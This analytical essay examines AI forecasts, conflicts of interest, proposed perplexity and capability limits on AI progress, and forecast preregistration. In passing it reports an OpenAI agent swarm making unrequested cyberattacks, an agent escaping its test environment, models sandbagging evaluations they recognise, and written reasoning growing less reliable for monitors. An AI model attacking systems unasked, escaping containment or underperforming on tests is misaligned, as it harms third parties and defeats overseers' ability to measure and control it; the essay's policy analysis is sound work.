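Barnett offered evidence that his beliefs came before Mechanize. He had been arguing against AI risk and a pause since at least 2023, and he said he had no plan to start an AI company until shortly before Mechanize began. Yudkowsky has argued his position for much longer, and he has changed direction when doing so could have harmed his own interests. In 2001 he told his main funder, who had been paying for a project to build AI as fast as possible, that making AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety work would not be finished in time, and MIRI shifted to warning the public. He also received a one-time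 gift of cryptocurrency, partly meant to leave him free to change his mind again.

The people arguing for MIRI were right that Mechanize creates the stronger financial interest. Yudkowsky may well have more of his reputation at stake, after more than twenty years of work on the same danger. Barnett thinks friends and colleagues influence people's views on AI far more than money does, which is plausible and would apply to both organizations. Selection explains well where both men's beliefs came from, so the dispute over pay does little to show which forecast is better.

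### The same forecast with different recommendations

On the weekend OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about the dangers of the acceleration. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI was still trying to build an automated researcher, partly because such a system could work on safety. The AI Futures Project starts from a similar forecast and concludes that companies should pause because they are not on track to align an automated researcher with human intentions.

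These disagreements are mainly about whether automated researchers would make AI safe before they made it too dangerous to control, and have little to do with dates. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way through recursive self-improvement safely, so its goal for 2028 is hard to justify by the forecast alone. It has said that it would slow or stop if the risk became unacceptable.

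People have also used opposite forecasts to defend building advanced AI. In 2023, OpenAI argued for building it partly on the grounds that starting early might make takeoff slower, and in 2026 it could point to how much safety work a fast-improving AI might do. Mechanize makes the same recommendation but assumes that automation will be gradual. Each argument may be sound, but a laboratory that would build AI under any forecast should give a reason that doesn't depend on a forecast.

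Some recommendations have a good reason to stay the same when the timeline changes. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* promises to argue that targeted policy is warranted whatever the outcome, because automated research changes the field either way. Yudkowsky and Soares would want to stop the development of superintelligence whether it was two years away or twenty, because they think it would kill everyone whenever it arrived. Their case depends heavily on their being right about the danger.

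### People whose forecasts moved against their interest

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has revised his forecast in both directions. His scenario *AI 2027* showed AI taking over coding completely by early 2027. The forecasters always thought this would probably take somewhat longer, but around the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was as late as the end of 2029, which made the scenario look premature. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, then judged that progress on measurable predictions had been only about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

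The forecasts have since moved back toward the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward to mid-2028, partly because new models were improving faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods in August and shortened the timelines slightly. Changing methods this often gives the group many chances to find one whose results it likes. But it published the late dates when they were embarrassing, and in November it admitted that its model had been wrong and tried to work out why.

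Pachocki's statements are a weaker example. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, he also promised big leaps ahead. Admitting that past progress was slow does a company little harm if the same sentence promotes its next product. His September call for an industry slowdown went more against OpenAI's interests, although the company could gain if a slowdown also held back its competitors.

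Ryan Greenblatt works on AI safety at Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose work seems more urgent if dangerous AI is close. In early 2025 he thought there were fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. In August he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual. The length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, and there had been no very large jumps.

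Greenblatt had little to gain from this conclusion, which made it unusually credible. He stayed cautious the following year. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. Laboratory leaders had far more to gain from their forecasts, but they seem to have been closer to the truth about the speedup.

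## Checking the limits on AI progress that laboratories propose

By late November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted limits on how fast AI advances, but they disagreed about what to measure. The choice matters commercially because a limit on one measure might stop a company months before a limit on another would. Their dispute is narrow and well documented, so all eight steps of the check can be applied to both companies.

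### Amodei's essays on pacing

In September, Amodei argued for slowing AI progress because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps, not necessarily in order. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, which would make it possible to verify other promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

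In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research.

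Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This would serve the interests of a company in front, since a rule that slows everyone equally preserves its lead. But Karpf, who emphasized Anthropic's lead, also reports that Altman and Musk responded favorably. They may have thought a slower leader would be easier to catch, or agreed with Amodei about the danger.

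### Perplexity as a limit

On November 22, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and not cross a limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

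A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

An average loss of 1.6 gives a perplexity of about 4.95, which means the model is about as unsure as someone guessing among five equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.5 gives a perplexity of about 4.48. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would forbid companies from going below some figure.

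Pachocki reported log-perplexity, which is the average loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. He expected further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know which. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of its own code held out of training. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

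Perplexity depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 240 on the same document. One company splits the document into 150 tokens, so its model has an average loss of 1.6 and a perplexity of about 4.95. The other splits it into 160 tokens, so its model has an average loss of 1.5 and a perplexity of about 4.48. A rule against perplexities below 4.5 would stop only the second company, although its model is no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

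Perplexity also describes a model only as it is at the end of pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practices tasks such as coding and the training rewards success. Both RL and more time to reason about a problem can make a model far more useful without lowering its perplexity.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki's article on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called the article a valuable contribution, but he objected to basing a limit on loss. He argued that loss doesn't reflect the gains from RL, that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to do more RL, which he thinks has greater alignment risks.

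His best evidence for the first objection came from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. But they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

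Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the numbers for models that outsiders can't use.

### Which company each limit would stop first

| What the limit would apply to | What it could miss | Which company it would stop first |
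|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | RL and extra reasoning time | Unknown; without a correction for tokens, probably Anthropic |
| Training compute | Better training methods | Unknown; a ceiling of 10^26 operations would have allowed most Claude models of 2026 |
| Tested abilities | Abilities that no test covers or that a model hides | OpenAI in early 2025; unknown for today's unreleased models |
| Outside evaluators' judgment | Whatever the evaluators can't see | Depends on the standard they apply |

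The two companies' loss curves can't be used to tell who is closer to a limit on perplexity, because each company used its own data and units. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned on the day of the proposal that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit than they were. OpenAI employees replied that they had made no specific proposal and that it would be easy to adjust for the difference in tokens.

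According to Anthropic's Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations of training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model). Without matching figures from OpenAI, this doesn't show which company a compute limit would favor. A compute limit also becomes looser every time someone finds a more efficient method. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity for that reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

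Published test scores are most informative about old models. On Anthropic's index, o3 scored 149 in 2025 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, so a limit of 145 would have stopped OpenAI first. By September 2026 Karpf considered Anthropic the leader, though he was talking largely about business. Neither the scores nor Karpf's view is much evidence about the models that the companies now use only internally, which a limit would probably affect first. Useful tests are also increasingly scarce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releasing models partly by pointing to upper limits on their risk. A test can no longer supply such a limit once models pass it.

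Outside evaluators could enforce any of these limits, or judge a company's safety evidence as a whole. A rule that only required companies to host evaluators would demand less change from Anthropic, which has already begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI is nearly as far along, since Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, has announced a pilot with it.

### Steps 1 to 3: claims, interests and dates

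OpenAI claims that companies should adopt common limits based partly on perplexity. In late November it was already measuring perplexity, and it was competing with a company that Karpf thought was beating it. An industry-wide limit could hold that competitor back. The range Pachocki singled out was below the 0.76 he reported, so the proposal did not yet require OpenAI to stop anything. The proposal therefore matches OpenAI's interests, but imperfectly, because a limit on loss would also restrain OpenAI's own pretraining, which had just begun to improve quickly.

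Anthropic argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit and that companies should track other measures too. This position also matches its interests, since it already had its own version of the capability index, had already admitted evaluators, and had reason to avoid a competitor's measure that might make its models look too advanced. Two details of the proposal suit Anthropic less. A measure of ability after all training would capture the gains its own models made from RL. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Volunteering a measure of how much AI speeds up research was also awkward, because METR had found that Anthropic's own speedup might already exceed a warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

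The underlying beliefs are older than the dispute. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay from September, traces OpenAI's interest in scaling to about 2017, when several projects kept improving with more computing power. The essay asked for mandatory safety standards and third-party auditors but did not suggest a limit based on perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had stated a preference for testing abilities before Kaplan wrote, and in September Amodei had asked for embedded evaluators. Selection therefore explains much of why OpenAI's scientists pay attention to pretraining and Anthropic's to testing, but less of why each company found a limit that did not restrict its current work.

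### Step 4: what outsiders said

Outsiders had already made most of Kaplan's arguments. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post on November 22, wrote that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities a company cares about. He also asked whether OpenAI meant to allow unlimited training after pretraining. On November 30, Mowshowitz listed two "obvious issues": perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters, and the scores of different model families are hard to compare. He still thought the measure was highly useful.

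These people raised their objections without waiting to learn what would suit Anthropic, and Mowshowitz criticized the company in the same article for failing to name a concrete alternative. Their agreement is therefore much better evidence for the objections than agreement from Kaplan's colleagues would be. OpenAI's proposal had outside support too. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits around, though she did not say it would be enough by itself. Davidmanheim observed that accounts sympathetic to OpenAI supported the proposal very quickly, but their support is weak evidence for it.

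### Steps 5 to 7: changed interests, opposite premises and costs

Nathan Calvin, who had no inside knowledge, strongly suspected that the evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's report included its loss figures. Anthropic released its figures twelve days after OpenAI released its own. OpenAI's release had changed Anthropic's interest in secrecy, because Anthropic had less to lose by going second and silence would have been embarrassing. But Kaplan also praised a competitor for doing something useful, which one would not have expected from Zarkesh's account of the company.

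Nothing comparable has yet tested OpenAI's support for limits. OpenAI will face a good test if one of its models approaches 0.70 before anyone has found a better way to monitor AI. If it then decides that perplexity was never a suitable measure, without citing anything new, it will be accepting objections it now has to answer, once they have become convenient for it.

The history of OpenAI's models allows a partial version of the opposite-premise step. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that almost all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity would have constrained the company very little in those years, but OpenAI proposed one only after pretraining had started to improve again. This timing suggests that OpenAI was not simply looking for a limit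 that would have no effect on it.

Both companies have made real but modest sacrifices. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. OpenAI also paused work on its strongest models after an agent escaped its test environment in September, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. These acts are decent evidence that both companies take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence about the metrics they propose, because neither has committed itself to stop at a particular number.

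### Step 8: whether the objections are right

Kaplan is right that loss misses too much to be the only limit. A limit is supposed to show that a model is no more capable than some level. A low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a capable model can also have a higher loss. The comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 shows how a limit based only on loss could stop the wrong model.

His capability scores require some trust because Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. But the conclusion doesn't depend on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. The acceleration was apparently driven by reasoning models, which companies produce mainly through RL.

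Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the best estimate of how much improvement in ability is not reflected in loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and used their perplexities and release dates to predict their scores on the public index. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained overall.

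If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, but he sensibly points out that halving the speed could still be worthwhile. Kaplan's objection is therefore a decisive reason not to use perplexity as the sole limit, but a much weaker reason not to use it as one of several, and Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" from the start.

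The objection about gaming is also correct, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a company changes its model so that it moves 10% of the probability of every sensible token to a nonsense token that never occurs. The model would still rank the sensible tokens in the same order, so it would be just as useful once the company ignored the nonsense token. But its average loss would rise by 0.105 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.9), which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale.

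An auditor with access to the model would notice such a crude trick. Subtler changes to training data or methods would be harder to detect, especially if the company had plausible reasons for them. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial but still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives. Kaplan's own measures can also be gamed, since a company could train a model to do badly on tests of ability, or a model might recognize a test and deliberately underperform. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to have inspectors under either proposal, but little reason to prefer Anthropic's.

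The evidence for the third objection is weaker. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, repeats the concern that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of RL. That seems very likely, but it is harder to say whether it would make AI more dangerous. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), says Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the practice settings in which models learn, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is the main source for this evidence, and the explanation partly blames fixable mistakes in training.

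Anthropic's case does get some support from the other side, however. In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that a model with generally good intentions can learn to bend its reasoning to reach a goal if its training rewards it for achieving very hard objectives. He wrote this before Anthropic had made its case, so he had no reason to help it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make bad traits more common. The paper, whose authors include employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that qualitative arguments currently dominate the subject.

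OpenAI has a good answer to the third objection that Kaplan's examples don't address. The company monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. Pachocki reports that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. A monitor may therefore have a record to read when an ability comes from long written reasoning, but not when it comes from pretraining. A limit on perplexity might restrain the progress that is hardest to monitor, even if it allowed plenty of progress from long written reasoning. This advantage would shrink if heavier RL also made the written reasoning less reliable, which Pachocki thinks is already happening to some extent.

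Kaplan's first two objections are correct, even though Anthropic benefits if people accept them. Most of the evidence for them is public, outsiders reached the same conclusions first, and the arithmetic would be the same if OpenAI had done it, so readers have little reason to discount them because of Anthropic's interest. That interest matters more for the claim that Anthropic's own set of measures would work better, because much of that claim depends on internal benchmarks and on incidents that only the company can fully investigate.

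Both companies' proposals have another problem. Stein-Perlman objected that while a company limits the models it trains, better methods accumulate, ready for use when the limit ends. Lorica reports that Anthropic itself raised this overhang argument against a limit on pretraining. It applies equally to the six-week delay that Anthropic had announced days earlier. Amodei's waiting period for using new models in AI research would at least slow the work on methods, if it were long enough.

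## Registering forecasts in advance

If OpenAI drops its proposal for limits on perplexity when its own models reach one of those limits, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the evidence changed or only the company's interest did. Preregistering a forecast helps because it fixes the prediction, the test and the test date before anyone knows the result.

Without those details, forecasters can defend almost any prediction, whatever happens. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, and that forecasters whose predictions look wrong can always reply that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Suppose a laboratory's staff say that a rival "could quickly catch up" if they paused. If the rival still hasn't caught up a year later, they can say that it came close, or that a year is quick. In Kunda's account, people give up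 a conclusion they like only when they can't construct a reasonable-looking case for it, and with a forecast this vague, the staff always can. Constructing that case would be much harder if they had registered an 80% chance that the rival would match their best model by June 30.

Wishful thinking can still lead a person to sincerely register a number that is too high. But the number is then on record, and a series of such numbers will show the direction of the person's bias.

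### Heart trials before and after registration

The most striking evidence for registering in advance comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. (Robert Kaplan is a health researcher, not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.) Before publishing, researchers had declared their main outcome in a public database for all 25 trials that appeared from 2000 on, but for none of the 30 earlier ones. Seventeen of the earlier trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the later ones (8%).

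A heart trial measures many things, such as blood pressure, strokes and deaths. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can pick whichever looks best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to choose afterwards, nearly half of these trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

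Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials might have tested new treatments against stronger comparison treatments, but the share that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Industry influence should have pushed the results the other way, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry money or donated medicines. Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin write that their design can't show that registration caused the drop.

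Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favor the drug as unregistered ones. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies had larger samples than similar unregistered studies, but no fewer positive results and no smaller effects. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, positive findings do seem to be rarer in registered reports, which journals review and provisionally accept before anyone knows the results.

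The difference may come from who enforces the plan. If nobody compares a registration with the final paper, it barely constrains the researchers. An AI laboratory that posted forecasts on its own website and graded them itself would have this weaker kind of registration.

### Whether forecasting moderates opinions

Making forecasts may also change the people who make them. The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes studied forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for many questions and are scored for accuracy. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), says tournaments might bring political opponents closer together because they reward people for changing their minds when the facts change. The paper, published in a journal in 2019, offers tentative evidence that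 they do. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, takes it to suggest that habitual forecasting may improve people's character.

This is encouraging, but the subject was political opinion, and few people's salaries depend on their view of a trade war. A more moderate opinion also isn't necessarily more accurate. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, placed many of his early 2025 forecasts halfway between a slow trend and a fast one, but AI followed the fast one.

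### From a strategic claim to a forecast

Suppose staff at laboratory A argue against delaying their next model by six months because "laboratory B will release one like it sooner." To register this claim as a forecast, they first have to specify a condition, such as "if A announces before March 1, 2027 that it will hold back a finished model for at least six months." If A makes no such announcement, the forecast is not scored.

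They also need a resolution rule that defines "one like it." An outside evaluator could test A's finished model on a fixed set of benchmarks and keep the score sealed. The question would resolve yes if, within the six months, B released a model to the general public that scored at least as high on the same tests.

Small details of a rule can decide the answer. In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked AI experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models had already been released. In the question about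 A and B, B might give its model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the rule should specify whether that counts as a release.

Both sides then register a probability and write down what each outcome would change. For example, A's staff might register 80% and an outside critic 40%.

| Outcome | A's staff will | The critic will |
|---|---|---|
| B releases an equal model within six months | Seek a joint delay before proposing another solo one | Stop asking A to delay alone |
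| B does not | Remove the claim from A's policy papers and reconsider a delay for the next model | Ask A for a longer delay next time |

If A's staff would oppose a delay no matter what B did, they should register a forecast about whatever would change their position rather than about B's behavior.

The 80% forecast doesn't show whether a delay by A would affect B, because B might have been about to release its model anyway. A's staff should also forecast the probability that B will release by the same date if A does not delay. If that figure is also 80%, they expect the delay to have no effect on B. If it is 95%, they believe that A's release would make B hurry, so a delay would slow the race a little.

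### Scoring two forecasters

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose A delays, and B releases nothing comparable in time:

A's staff: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The critic: (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16

Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

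Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score. If A's staff believe the chance is 70% and register 70%, they should expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). If they register 90% because it helps their case, they should expect 0.25 (0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9²).

The result had a 20% chance on the staff's view and a 60% chance on the critic's, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favor the critic by three to one. This is only one question, though, and the result of another could reverse that preference.

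A forecaster's average over many questions is more informative than a single forecast, if nobody picked the questions to suit the result. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared them with prices on the betting site Polymarket for 16 US Senate races in November 2026. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) highlights several races, including three that the Democrat won.

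| Race | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Polymarket's probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 0.230 | 43% | 0.325 |
| Ohio | 85% | 0.023 | 74% | 0.068 |
| Michigan | 84% | 0.026 | 75% | 0.063 |
| **Average** | | **0.093** | | **0.152** |

On these three races the superforecasters look far better. Over all 16 races the gap was much smaller, 0.086 against 0.101, assuming the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was not finished. Good Judgment published the full averages, so readers can see the difference. A company could have made itself look better, without saying anything false, by publishing only its favorite examples.

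### Who underestimated AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, while experts gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

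Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics like nuclear weapons and renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a formula that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The tournament also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. So the experts' better guesses about AI benchmarks don't show that they were right about extinction or that the superforecasters were wrong. The test was not very sensitive, however. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for some of each person's score, which would make a real connection harder to see.

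LEAP has continued this work every month since 2025, and its forecasters have mostly missed in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared some of their forecasts and his own with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 94% by September 2026 |
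| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic. In his judgment, a reader would have done well to take what those leaders predicted for the next six months and expect it in six to 18 months.

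The superforecasters had no AI company to defend, but their forecasts were less accurate than those of people who did. Disinterest protects a forecaster from one source of error but doesn't supply knowledge of the subject. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

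Todd has an interest in this conclusion, because critics had accused him of repeating company hype in his 2025 article on AGI. He reports his misses in detail, including the 7% chance he gave to AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. But whether forecasts are too high or too low also depends on the questions. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo mention, respondents expected AI to score 88% on a well-known coding benchmark by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. A researcher who scored her own registered predictions for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence had made the same two mistakes.

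LEAP's superforecasters have since changed their minds more than its experts have. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while the experts' estimate rose 0.20. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also from the institute, reports that superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. But both groups' median forecasts for the longest software task AI could reliably complete at the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

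### The latest scores for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it makes many numerical predictions for specific dates. Its forecasters grade it themselves, and their results show how much discretion a grader still has after a prediction is fixed.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got their February 2026 figure, 65% of the scenario's pace, by averaging over categories. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which is a sensible reason, but they gave it after seeing the results. One measure, the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, was at either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace. The lower figure used the graph they had originally published, which contained an error, and the higher one used a typical run of the model behind it.

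In August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. They had removed some old predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. One of those forecasts was clearly too high. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on the coding benchmark, and the best model scored 74.5%. Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the two grades hard to compare.

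The forecasters' misses were mostly social and political. In the scenario, China's government merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the forecasters found no sign that this had happened. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters could excuse any miss by replacing the measure afterward. Registering the measure in advance at least lets readers see when it has been replaced.

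Using METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November this speedup had moved five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue is ahead too. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The group also acknowledged in August that it might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing numbers for its model. It tried to choose them without looking at the results, but disclosed that Lifland had looked at a simplified version first. Few organizations with a stake in AI disclose this much about how they reached their numbers. On the whole, *AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts of AI's technical progress, but less reliable about how governments and the public would respond.

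### What registration can't settle

That pattern is a problem for macrostrategy, which depends heavily on how governments and rivals act. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) also finds it in an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, where the technical forecasts held up but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. A laboratory's good record of forecasting benchmark results is therefore little evidence that it can predict what Beijing would do during a pause.

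Counterfactuals are harder still, because nobody will ever see what Laboratory B would have done if Laboratory A had made the other choice. Even the observed outcome can mislead. A would be most likely to delay after a frightening incident, which might make B delay too, and an observer might then conclude that A's delay had caused B's. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses elections to make the general point. If a bad economy helps one party win and then continues, a forecast that the economy will be bad if that party wins can be correct even though the party did no harm.

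LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe need the same caution. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A world with slow progress might be safer for reasons other than the pace, so the gap doesn't show that slowing AI down would remove eight percentage points of risk. However, the panelists did offer a causal explanation, that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

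AI forecasters may eventually help, because they can work through thousands of combinations of circumstances that would exhaust a person. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no significant difference in performance on ordinary questions between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. But Alexander writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now testing causal forecasts with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

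A different problem with forecasts about catastrophe is that they resolve too late to be useful. The tournament asked about risks up to 2100, and its next group of questions resolves in 2030. Smaller events can come sooner. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. But if one happened next year, people who expect extinction could call it a first step toward extinction, while others could call it the warning that would make governments act in time. The event could count against either side only if both had registered their interpretations beforehand.

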